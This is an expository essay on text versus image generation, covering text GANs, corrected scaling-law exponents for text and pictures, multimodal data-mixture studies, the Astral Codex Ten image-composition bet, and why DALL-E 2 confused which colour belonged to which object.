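Most text GANs avoided the difficulty by starting as ordinary language models and adding a little adversarial training at the end. In tests, the adversarial training brought no improvement. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (2019), de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues trained a text GAN without starting from a language model. The discriminator in their system, ScratchGAN, scores the sentence after every word, so the generator gets useful feedback even when the whole sentence is obviously fake. They also averaged over very large batches of sentences to reduce noise, and kept the discriminator from memorizing its examples.

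ScratchGAN came close to an ordinary language model of similar design, though the result depended on the measure. On news sentences, its perplexity was 154, almost 1.9 bits per word worse than the language model's 42, while random output scored 5,725. Perplexity favors the language model, which was trained to minimize it, whereas a GAN isn't penalized for sentences it never writes. ScratchGAN did slightly better on a measure that compares the overall meaning of generated and real sentences, but its wording was less consistent from one word to the next.

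De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also showed that some of these measures are weak tests of quality. A simple program that looked only at short runs of words scored almost as well as real text on a standard test of wording, although its sentences were very poor. They trained all their models on single sentences, so even a clear win for ScratchGAN would not have shown that it could write a coherent page.

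### How much was due to the method

Next-token training avoids the gradient problem because it adjusts probabilities, which vary continuously, instead of choosing words. It raises the probability of the word that actually came next.

It also avoids the blurring that made GANs so useful for pictures. When several pictures are possible, a program that minimizes pixel error produces their average, which is blurry even if each picture is sharp. A language model that gives both "he" and "she" a high probability draws one of them at random and never writes a mixture. Blau and Michaeli's method for perfect realism draws from the possible originals in the same way. Language models also have a counterpart to the blank squares. The blog post on text generation cites a 2019 finding that GPT-2's text became bland and repetitive when it searched for the most probable continuation instead of drawing at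 random.

Much of the delay in adversarial text generation was therefore due to the method. GPT-2 arrived in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, both through next-token training, much sooner than the text GANs of 2018 would have led anyone to expect. The blog post had warned that larger models alone might not fix the decline in quality over long passages, and that progress would probably require reinforcement learning. GPT-3 wrote far longer coherent passages mainly because it was larger and had more data. Reinforcement learning became important later, for other abilities as well.

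Some of the gap still comes from the task itself. StyleGAN's generator draws faces that pass for photographs with about 26 million parameters, while the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion and could not keep count of three trophies. Some of that difference arises because GPT-2 had to cover a much wider range of subjects, but a story also contains more facts that must agree with one another than a portrait does. Because the face and text generators differed in method, size and breadth of subject, the order in which they succeeded is weak evidence that writing is closer to general intelligence than drawing is.

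## Comparing text and images by scaling laws

A fairer comparison of images and text than StyleGAN against GPT-2 would train the same kind of network to predict the next token in each, and measure how quickly the loss falls as training grows. OpenAI researchers did this in 2020, and the loss seemed to fall far more slowly for text than for images. Most of that gap came from fitting different formulas to the two.

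### Loss as a function of computation

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as a model, its data or its computation grows. For computation, it usually has this form:

L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^γ

C is the computation used in training, E is the irreducible loss, and the second term is the reducible loss. Researchers choose E, C₀ and γ to fit their measurements. They often measure C in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations.

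The exponent γ determines how quickly the reducible loss falls as computation increases. Using k times as much computation divides this loss by k^γ, so halving it takes 2^(1/γ) times as much computation. That is 4 times as much if γ is 0.5 and 1,024 times as much if γ is 0.1.

### The 2020 figures

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, on several kinds of data. For images, they used about 100 million pictures from the web, shrunk to 8 by 8, 16 by 16 or 32 by 32 pixels. They wrote out each picture row by row as a list of red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and the model predicted each value from the ones before it. Each value was one token, so the smallest pictures became 192 tokens and the largest 3,072. For text, they used the published results for GPT-3.

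| Data | Exponent γ | Extra computation needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 76 times |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 1,024 times |
| Text | 0.048 | 1.9 million times |

At face value, halving the loss on text requires an increase in computation about 1,800 times as large as halving it on the largest images does. This could support the view that writing is AI-complete and drawing is not, because text would seem to contain far more patterns that only enormous models can learn.

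### The missing constant

The figures for text and images measure different things. The image formulas include the constant E, but the text formula is just (C₀ / C)^0.048. Henighan and colleagues explain that they could not estimate the entropy of natural language even with the largest language models. So 38 times the computation halves the reducible loss on small pictures, while 1.9 million times the computation is supposed to halve the entire loss on text, including the irreducible part.

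Suppose a model has a loss of 3 nats per token, of which 2 are irreducible, and the true exponent for the remaining 1 nat is 0.15. Doubling the computation reduces that 1 nat to 0.90, so the total falls to 2.90. Fitting a power law with no constant term to these two totals gives an exponent of 0.048, the same as the published figure for text. In general, the apparent exponent is the true one multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, which here is a third.

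Leaving out the constant for images as well would reverse the ranking. The formula for 32 by 32 images gives a model trained with one petaflop-day a loss of 2.35 nats per color value, of which 2.21 are irreducible. The reducible share is 6 percent, so the apparent exponent would be about 0.006, an eighth of the exponent for text.

Later work on text found the same effect. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six public language models with and without a constant, and the exponent for model size changed by nearly a factor of two. According to the paper, the same probably applies to the 2020 text fit. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies of text get an exponent of about 0.05 if they leave out the constant.

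A fit that includes the constant already exists. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to its limited training.

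This formula has no C in it, but training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C is roughly 6ND. Suppose that N grows as C^a as the budget increases, which means D grows as C^(1−a). The size term then shrinks as C^(−αa) and the training term as C^(−β(1−a)). If one of them shrank more slowly, it would eventually make up most of the loss, so the best plan makes them shrink at the same rate. That requires αa = β(1−a), which gives a = β/(α+β). Both terms then shrink with the exponent

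γ = αβ / (α+β).

Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of 0.339 and 0.285, which give γ = 0.155. Halving the reducible loss on text therefore takes 88 times as much computation.

Their fit contained a modest error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original measurements from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which give γ = 0.178 and a halving factor of 49. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all the training runs instead of adding them up. The reported margins of error were also far too narrow, since margins that small would have required about 600,000 training runs.

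With the constant included, text therefore has a halving factor of between 49 and 88, which is inside the range of 38 to 1,024 for pictures. The factor of nearly 2 million came mostly from the formula. Text is close to 16 by 16 pictures on this measure, and models reduce their reducible loss faster on text than on 32 by 32 pictures.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) roughly reproduced the low figure for text from the higher one. They generated artificial results from the formula with a constant, kept to small models, and left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, as earlier researchers had. When they fitted these results without a constant, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, compared with the 0.057 that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published for text in 2020.

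Pearce and Song warn that mixing such conventions makes comparisons between studies misleading. The corrected comparison also mixes them, since Henighan and colleagues left out the vocabulary parameters for images while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them for text. The effect should be smaller for images, because a color value has only 256 possibilities, while a text vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries.

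### When one team measures both

Two teams have avoided much of this problem by fitting the formula with a constant to both kinds of data themselves. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, covered seven kinds of data, including program code and speech. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, covered text, images and audio. Their published values of α and β give these exponents for computation:

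| Team | Data | Exponent γ | Extra computation needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | Program code | 0.17 | 57 times |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | Text | 0.10 | 1,100 times |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | Images | 0.065 | 43,000 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Text | 0.17 | 59 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Images | 0.25 | 16 times |

The teams disagree about whether models learn text or images faster. Their estimates for text alone differ by a factor of almost 20. In the 2023 results, the exponents for code and ordinary text are further apart than those for ordinary text and images.

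Part of the explanation is how each team turned pictures into tokens. Both used a separate program that replaces small patches of a picture with codes from a fixed list. Aghajanyan and colleagues used a list of 8,192 codes and tested the pictures without captions. Khandelwal and colleagues used about 131,000 codes, and their image loss includes the caption text. They say their exponents probably depend on these choices and on the data.

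The irreducible loss depends heavily on how pictures are encoded. In the 2020 study, Henighan and colleagues encoded the same 64 by 64 pictures with either 256 or 1,024 codes each. The irreducible loss was 1,047 nats per picture with 256 codes and 3,246 with 1,024. The loss was lower with 256 codes because that encoding discarded more detail before the model saw the pictures. Text encodings usually keep every letter, so they don't lower the loss in this way.

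The exponents therefore don't support a fixed ranking of text and images. Changing the image size, the encoding or the text dataset is enough to reverse the order.

### How far models are from predicting pictures perfectly

An exponent gives only the rate of improvement. The same formulas also estimate how much a model still has to learn, and by that measure pictures look surprisingly hard. The table gives the totals for whole pictures, and its third column is calculated from the fitted formulas for a model trained with one petaflop-day of compute.

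| Picture size | Irreducible loss (nats) | Reducible loss at 1 petaflop-day (nats) | Petaflop-days needed to leave 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 602 | 4 | 1.9 × 10^3 |
| 16 × 16 | 2,026 | 43 | 1.7 × 10^10 |
| 32 × 32 | 6,806 | 440 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

A model with 1 nat left to learn is close to perfect. It typically gives the actual picture about 37 percent of the probability that the best possible predictor would give it. Models with about a billion parameters came near this level on the 8 by 8 pictures, which show little more than blurry patches of color.

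A near-perfect model of 32 by 32 pictures, about the size of a small icon, would take more compute than anyone could provide. Hoffmann and colleagues used about 6,700 petaflop-days to train Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and the image model would take about 4 × 10^22 times as much.

The exact number is unreliable because the exponent of 0.10 is rounded. If it were really 0.095 or 0.105, the answer would be closer to 10^28 or 10^25 petaflop-days. Henighan and colleagues also noticed that, if extended far enough, their trend for computation predicts a lower loss than their trend for data allows, so at least one of the trends must break down before that point.

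A passage of text with 3,072 tokens, as many as in one of these pictures, is a little over 2,000 words long. According to the two fits for text, a model like Chinchilla has between 480 and 700 nats left to learn about such a passage. Reducing that to 1 nat would take roughly 10^19 to 10^22 petaflop-days. This is thousands of times less compute than the picture would take, though it is also far out of reach and the extrapolation is just as doubtful. A tiny photograph may therefore be harder to predict exactly than several pages of prose.

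Images are easy to generate only if the standard is whether they look real to a viewer, who will accept any plausible detail. StyleGAN's faces passed for photographs even though they had about a thousand times as many pixels as these icon-sized images. Henighan and colleagues did not expect any practical task to need a perfect model of images.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much computation a useful image model would need in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*. They trained networks to predict pixels one at a time, then tested them on naming the object in a picture and on filling in the picture's missing lower half. Extending their trends to 10^24 operations, or about 12,000 petaflop-days, they predicted convincing completions and 85 percent accuracy at naming objects in 64-by-64-pixel pictures. This is a large extrapolation, since their biggest test used less than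 a thousandth of that computation. But 10^24 operations is more than 20 orders of magnitude below the estimate for near-perfect prediction.

Yan and colleagues expect this kind of training to become practical within five years if the computation used to train leading models keeps growing four- to fivefold a year. But methods designed to learn useful features from images can already recognize objects with similar accuracy using about 2,000 times less computation.

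### How much data each medium needs

Researchers have recently studied how developers should divide a growing computing budget between a larger model and more data. This question doesn't require a common unit of loss, because each medium is compared only with itself at different budgets. For text, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size and the best amount of data both grow roughly as the square root of computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice held up under various changes to the analysis.

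*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, March 2026), from Meta and New York University, reported that images need relatively more data than text as computation grows. The researchers trained each model on both text and images. At each of several amounts of computation (C), they tried models of different sizes and found which size had the lowest loss. The best amount of data grew as C^0.63 for images and C^0.53 for text. With ten times the computation, the best amount rises 4.3 times for image tokens but only 3.4 times for text tokens.

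A single model has only one size, so it can't follow both rules. As a model grows from one billion parameters to 100 billion, the amount of image data it needs relative to text grows 14-fold, and by a trillion parameters it has grown 51-fold. Developers then have to train too little on images or too much on text.

The conflict was milder in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks and send each token through only a few of them. In these models, the data exponent was 0.64 for images and 0.59 for text. By the same arithmetic, a thousandfold increase in parameters in use would raise the relative need for image data only about 10-fold. Tong and colleagues also found that one such model learned to use more of its subnetworks for text than for images, though this split was not built in. They conclude that images require more data than text but fewer parameters.

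This doesn't necessarily show that text takes more understanding, because the experiment treated text and images differently. Before the images reached the main model, they went through SigLIP 2, a separate network already trained on pictures paired with text. SigLIP 2 did some of the interpretation, and its parameters stayed fixed as the main model grew. The two losses also measured different things. The text loss was the usual cross-entropy on the next token, while the image loss was the squared error of a diffusion-style model as it removed noise.

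Other studies have not found the same gap. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (July 2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues fed patches of each picture directly into the model, without a pretrained image network. The data exponent for text was about 0.35. For material that combined pictures and text, it rose from 0.31 to 0.38 as the researchers increased that material's share of the training data. So the mixed material needed relatively less data than text in one blend and relatively more in another. The model reads pictures but answers in text, so the loss on the mixed material probably reflects how well it reads pictures more than how well it could draw them.

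All of these exponents are well below the 0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues did not count vocabulary parameters. Pearce and Song had shown that leaving them out makes larger models look like a better use of compute than they are.

Khandelwal and colleagues scored images and text with the same kind of loss and found an exponent of 0.50 for both, so the greater need for image data in the Meta experiment may be specific to that experiment. The need is clearer for raw pixels. Yan and colleagues calculated that a pixel model should be trained on more than 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for a text model, because a single pixel carries very little meaning. A reader can infer fur, whiskers and behavior from the word "cat", while a gray pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky.

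It is also unclear how much of what a model learns from one medium carries over to the other. Wu and colleagues estimated that adding three tokens of mixed material for every ten of text reduced the text needed to reach a given text loss by about 10 percent, but increased total computation by 17 percent because the model had to process the extra material. Khandelwal and colleagues instead found that images interfered with learning from text. In a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images canceled the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. If the two media taught mostly the same knowledge of the world, the benefit would probably be larger and more consistent.

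### How little of the loss concerns what a picture shows

A caption describes a picture, so it should help a model predict the pixels. To measure how much, Henighan and colleagues trained models on pictures with captions, then compared the loss on each picture with and without its caption. For models with about a billion parameters, a caption reduced this loss by about 8 nats on average. That is enough information to pick out one of 3,000 equally likely possibilities, but by their fitted formula the loss on a whole 32 by 32 picture was about 6,600 nats. The caption therefore reduced the loss by about 0.1%. In the other direction, a picture gave their best models as much information about its caption as two or three words of text.

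This is partly because web captions often have little to do with their pictures and the models used captions poorly. Still, most of the loss on a picture clearly comes from shading and texture. As with text, a small difference in loss is hard to interpret. One model's loss could be 8 nats lower than another's because it recognized what the picture showed, or because it was slightly better at predicting the grain of a wall.

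A test of image recognition gave a similar result. Henighan and colleagues further trained their models of 32 by 32 pixel images to name the objects in photographs. Above about 10 million parameters, the loss on predicting pixels flattened near its estimated minimum, but the error rate at naming objects kept falling along the same trend as the models grew. Networks that had never learned to predict pixels did not improve in this way, because the larger ones memorized their training examples.

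The researchers suggest that the last small part of the reducible loss may contain a lot of information about what pictures mean. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that learning to predict pixels protects a large network from memorizing examples later. Either way, someone watching only the loss would have thought progress was nearly over while recognition was still improving.

The best amount of training data can also depend on what the model is used for. Yan and colleagues found that it grew with compute C as C^0.44 for naming objects but as C^0.51 for completing pictures. The amount that minimized pixel loss was close to the best amount for naming objects and too small for completing pictures. Some image generators, such as StyleGAN, do not assign probabilities to the images they produce, so they have no loss in bits or nats to compare with GPT-2's.

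The exponents don't measure how much reasoning a task requires, either. Henighan and colleagues also trained models on computer-generated problems in algebra, arithmetic, calculus and probability. The exponent was 0.17, between those for the 8 by 8 and the 16 by 16 pictures.

The mathematics results also cast doubt on the constant E. Every answer followed from its question, so the true irreducible loss was zero, but the fitted formula put it at 0.14 nats per character. A training setting may have distorted that fit, and a second fit, by model size, gave 0.28. Evidently, when a formula is fitted to small models, E can include loss from patterns they have not begun to learn. The same could be true of text. For example, a model that can't factor large numbers can't reliably predict their prime factors, and a fitted E would wrongly include the resulting loss.

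## Image tasks that need language and world knowledge

Unlike an invented face, a picture made from a description has to match that description as well as look realistic. If someone asks for a man looking at a cat in a top hat, a flawless picture of a man in a top hat is a failure. Early lists of AI-complete problems included vision, meaning the interpretation of pictures. In 2022 a blog reader called Vitor said that drawing pictures from descriptions was also AI-complete, and bet $100 on it.

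### The bet

Soon after OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to design stained-glass windows with it. He found that it followed his requests only loosely. When he asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath, most of the shapes and colors appeared, but in the wrong combinations. When he asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder, one of the results was a creature that was half woman and half raven.

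Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, perhaps within months. Vitor thought the mistakes showed that DALL-E 2 had no internal model of the world. Vitor argued that language models had the same fault, because they did well only at vague requests such as poems and loosely plotted stories. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," Vitor wrote, and offered to bet.

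Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* explains why Alexander accepted. He had given a newer version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed in Gary Marcus's tests, including the trophies and the cookies. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was. He expected image generators to improve in the same way as they got larger, without any new ideas.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms. On June 1, 2025, Alexander would pick the best image generator that either of them could access, and it would make ten pictures for each of five prompts. He would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement. The table shows how successive generators did. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labeling company Surge, and his staff judged the pictures from September 2022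 and January 2024, and Alexander judged the others.

| Prompt | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, Sept. 2022 | DALL-E 3, Jan. 2024 | Imagen 3, Dec. 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
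| Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Alexander first claimed to have won the bet in September 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reports that Google's Imagen succeeded on three of the five prompts, Google's Parti on two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion on none. Imagen would not generate images of people, so Alexander had replaced the people in the prompts with robots.

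Commenters on Astral Codex Ten objected that no bell hung from the llama's tail and that nothing marked the robot as a farmer. Several also thought the robots had made the test easier. A generator that relies on what usually appears together will put a top hat on the man, since pictures of men in top hats are common. But robots rarely wear them, so the generator may put the hat on the cat without having followed the sentence. Chen's team accepted only the cat image, and Alexander agreed to wait.

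Prediction market users then put the chance of success by the end of 2023 at 62 percent. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, ruled that both programs had failed. At the end of 2024, the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gave Google's newer model, Imagen 3, four out of five. Alexander counted three, which would have been just enough to succeed.

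On June 1, 2025, the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o, available since March, got all five right. Branwen agreed that Alexander had won, and Alexander (2025) announced the win on July 8. Alexander had first guessed that this would take a few months, which was much too optimistic, but it did happen within three years.

The terms left a lot of room for luck. A generator that gets every detail right in only one picture out of ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries at a prompt, and about a 77 percent chance of passing at least three prompts out of five. GPT-4o did much better, drawing all five scenes correctly on the first try, which the unreliable generator would do once in 100,000 attempts.

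### What the bet settled

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but not that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts and their relations. The five prompts had been public for three years, and a company can fix any known failure by adding suitable training pictures. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle unpublished prompts.

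Marcus had found new failures within minutes. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Each number was closer to the usual one than Marcus had requested, much as DALL-E 2 had put the fox's lipstick on the astronaut.

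Changing the public prompts is an easy way to test the worry about them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten slightly changed two of Marcus's own examples from 2022. GPT-4o correctly drew a purple sphere on a red block on a blue cube with a white cylinder nearby. It also drew a horse riding a cowboy, a reversal that had been very hard for earlier generators. Marcus himself got a correct picture of a scientist in a nightclub with a basketball balanced on a frisbee, and he called GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2. So the improvement extended well beyond the five prompts.

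GPT-4o still made a mistake when Alexander asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a given headline, while a raven with a key sat on its shoulder. It got most of this right but put the raven on a shoulder that didn't belong to the fox. Alexander compared the problem to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and expected image generators to overcome it by drawing part of a picture, checking the prompt and continuing. One commenter fixed the picture in roughly this way, by having Google's Gemini add a bird on the other shoulder and then remove the misplaced one.

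The deeper disagreement was about what such mistakes prove. Marcus thought they show that the systems have no model of the world. In a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answered that people acquire such a model gradually. He had asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus used to test GPT-2 and GPT-3. The child got 73 percent right, and GPT-3 got 63 percent. Nobody would conclude from the child's mistakes that the child lacked an essential faculty. One child and a few questions are weak evidence, but they do show that a silly answer can come from an ability that is still developing.

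Marcus predicted that failures of composition would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He could well be right, but that wouldn't support Vitor's case much, because anyone can find a failure by adding enough details to a prompt, however much the generator understands. A generator that gets each detail right 95 percent of the time will produce a perfect picture for 77 percent of prompts with five details and 36 percent of prompts with twenty.

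### A red cube on top of a blue cube

OpenAI's researchers knew about the problem before Alexander encountered it. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), the paper that describes DALL-E 2, reports that the model often mixed up the colors when asked for "a red cube on top of a blue cube". The cause is how DALL-E 2 passes information from the caption to the picture.

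DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the caption belongs to the picture and different when it doesn't. DALL-E 2 then works in three steps:

1. A first network reads the caption and predicts the CLIP embedding of a picture that would suit it.
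2. A second network draws a picture of 64 by 64 pixels from that embedding.
3. Two super-resolution networks enlarge the picture to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

The embedding has the same length whether the caption is "a dog" or a paragraph. Suppose it recorded only which properties are present. Then "a red cube on top of a blue cube" and "a blue cube on top of a red cube" would both be recorded as "red, blue, two cubes, one on top of the other". The drawing network would get the same input for both captions, so it would have to guess which color goes on top. It might even color both cubes purple or give each a patch of both colors.

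Recording how colors and shapes are arranged takes more room than recording which ones are present. With eight colors and eight shapes, there are 16 properties but 64 kinds of colored object, and 4,096 ways to put one kind on top of another. A list of 1,024 numbers can encode these combinations without a separate entry for each, but a model learns to encode them only if doing so helps with its training task.

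CLIP's training did little to teach it which properties belong to which object. Branwen points out in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, written soon after DALL-E 2 appeared, that the training rarely makes CLIP compare two pictures with the same objects in a different arrangement. If the other captions describe dogs and beaches, CLIP can pick the right one from the word "cube" alone. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) shows that CLIP could recognize colors and shapes but did no better than chance at deciding which color went with which shape.

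Ramesh and colleagues also tested the embedding separately from the reading of the caption. They used CLIP to embed an actual picture, then had DALL-E 2 redraw the picture from the embedding alone. DALL-E 2 still swapped colors between objects. No caption was involved, so the embedding itself must have lost the information about which color belonged to which object, or stored it in a form that the drawing network could not use.

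They had foreseen some of this and given the drawing network a second route to the caption, which bypassed CLIP. It offered little help, even though its text network had four times as many parameters as CLIP's (about 1.2 billion, judging by its published dimensions). The reason may be that training withheld the caption half the time but the CLIP embedding only a tenth of the time, so the drawing network could have learned to rely on the embedding.

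OpenAI's earlier program GLIDE, which didn't use a CLIP embedding as an intermediate step, did better with the cubes. DALL-E 2 gave up some accuracy for variety. People who compared the two programs found DALL-E 2's pictures more varied 70 percent of the time, but closer to the caption only 45 percent of the time. The failure that Vitor attributed to the lack of a world model was therefore partly a side effect of DALL-E 2's design.

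### Better readers for the same painters

If the difficulty is on the text side, improving how a model processes captions should help more than improving how it generates images. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested this at Google with Imagen, in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. They used the 4.6-billion-parameter text encoder, the part that turns words into numbers, from T5, a language model trained only on text. They kept the encoder fixed while they trained the image generator, so whatever the encoder contributed came from text alone.

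Imagen also uses a separate list of numbers from T5 for each token instead of a single summary. Each list depends on the surrounding words, so the list for the first "cube" can record that this cube is red and on top, and the list for the second that it is blue and underneath. The image network can use any of these lists while drawing. When the researchers combined the lists into one summary, the results got noticeably worse.

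They then compared the effects of enlarging the text encoder and the image network. Moving from the smallest T5 encoder to the largest improved both the quality of the images and their match to the caption. Enlarging the image network from 300 million to 2 billion parameters also helped, but considerably less. The comparison favors the text encoder, because the largest T5 encoder is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest, while the image network grew only about sevenfold. Still, it shows that the images could be improved a great deal without changing the image network.

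Another comparison kept the image network at one billion parameters and changed only the encoder. T5 and CLIP scored about the same on ordinary captions. The researchers also wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts in 11 categories such as counting, colors, positions and unlikely scenes ("a horse riding an astronaut"). Human raters preferred the pictures made with T5 in every category. Both encoders supplied a list of numbers for each token here, so T5's advantage came from its greater size or from its training on text, but the experiment doesn't show which.

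The evidence on whether super-resolution needs language is mixed. Ramesh and colleagues saw no benefit from giving the caption to the networks that enlarge DALL-E 2's images, which supports the idea that enhancement doesn't need language. But Saharia and colleagues found that access to the caption was critical for their super-resolution networks.

*Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) changed only the numbers that Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old image generator, receives from its text encoder. The generator's score for putting the right color on the right object rose from 0.38 to 0.54, and its scores for texture and shape also rose. Evidently, the image network could already draw many of these scenes.

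Later developers mostly followed Imagen. According to *oboro* (2025), Stable Diffusion XL used two CLIP encoders, which helped with nuance but not with sentence structure. The larger gain came when Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combined CLIP with T5. OpenAI went further with GPT-4o, in which image generation is part of the language model itself and can use the concepts the model learned from text. Before that, according to davidyat.es' *Adventures in pixel space* (2025), ChatGPT wrote an expanded prompt and sent it to DALL-E 3, a separate program.

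Imagen passed only one of the prompts under Chen's judging, so a good encoder was not enough. The later generators that passed more of them also differed in size, training pictures and design, and their makers have published too little to show how much each change contributed.

### Adding text to a fixed supply of pictures

A more direct test is to train models on the same pictures with different amounts of text. Researchers at Meta and Oxford did this in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (August 2026), using a series of 2.3-billion-parameter models that learned text and pictures together from scratch. Each was trained on 50 billion image tokens and 0, 12.5, 33, 75 or 200 billion tokens of web text, so that text made up 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the total.

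Models got better at both generating and understanding images as the share of text in their training data rose. The images they generated matched the descriptions better and combined objects more accurately. After further training on questions about images, the models trained on more text also did better on all four groups of tests. The gains were largest for questions that need knowledge, such as those about science diagrams, and for reading text and charts. The gains for basic perception were smaller but steadier. The same trends appeared when the models used raw pixels instead of an image encoder that had learned from captions.

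In the other direction, adding up to 200 billion tokens of image-generation data to a fixed amount of text or image-understanding data had little effect on performance on text or image understanding.

This looks like strong evidence that learning from text helps models with image tasks, but some of the advantage may have come from extra training. The researchers added text without removing anything, so the model with 80 percent text had five times as much training as the model with none.

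Another experiment in the same work paired pictures with meaningless text in which every word was one letter repeated a few times. This reduced the image loss by more than real web text did. Such text contains no information about the world, so a lower image loss is not evidence that knowledge has passed from language to pictures. The paper does not report whether meaningless text also helps a model follow a description, which is the ability the bet is about.

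A comparison with a fixed total number of training tokens is more informative. The researchers trained two models with 13.5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens each, and in both they used a quarter of the tokens for picture-reading.

| | Balanced mixture | Mixture with more text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 50% | 70% |
| Picture-reading | 25% | 25% |
| Picture-making | 25% | 5% |
| GenEval score (higher is better) | 0.467 | 0.482 |
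| Average on questions about images | 41.4 | 43.1 |
| Image loss (lower is better) | 0.261 | 0.272 |

GenEval checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. The second model scored slightly better on it with a fifth of the image-generation data, although images seem to need more data than text in some other experiments. Its image loss was slightly worse, so training on image generation apparently mattered more for getting the pixels right, while training on text mattered more for following instructions. The differences are small and come from one run of each mixture, so they are at most suggestive.

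The researchers also tested individual concepts, using computer-generated scenes of colored shapes. They removed a concept from the image-generation training data but kept it in the captions and questions, then asked the model to draw it. If the missing concept was a color or shape, the model failed completely. If it was a spatial relation, a size or a number of objects, the model did better than one trained without the concept in any of its data. So a model can use some of what it learns about relations, sizes and numbers from other tasks when it draws, but it has to learn how to draw a color or shape from image-generation examples that contain it.

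### What current generators can do

Rendering text inside images has improved the most. DALL-E 2 could not draw a sign reading "deep learning". Ramesh and colleagues suspected that CLIP's embedding did not record spelling, and noted that the program received captions as word fragments, which obscure the letters. In a mid-2026 note to *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, Branwen reports that several generators, including Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images-2.0, can render large amounts of text accurately, and that people have largely forgotten the problem. This accuracy applies to text that the user supplies or the model composes, but when Nano Banana Pro had to restore blurred Chinese characters, it invented some.

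Counting and spatial relations have been less reliable. The GenEval scores from August 2026 are below 0.5 out of 1, but they come from research models built to compare training mixtures and are weak evidence about commercial products. The mid-2025 tests of GPT-4o are better evidence, though they only set a minimum for the generators that have replaced it. GPT-4o placed blocks correctly and kept track of who was riding whom, but it failed with the three-headed bear. *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation* describes the same pattern among early users, who had excellent control of specific details until a request contained too many.

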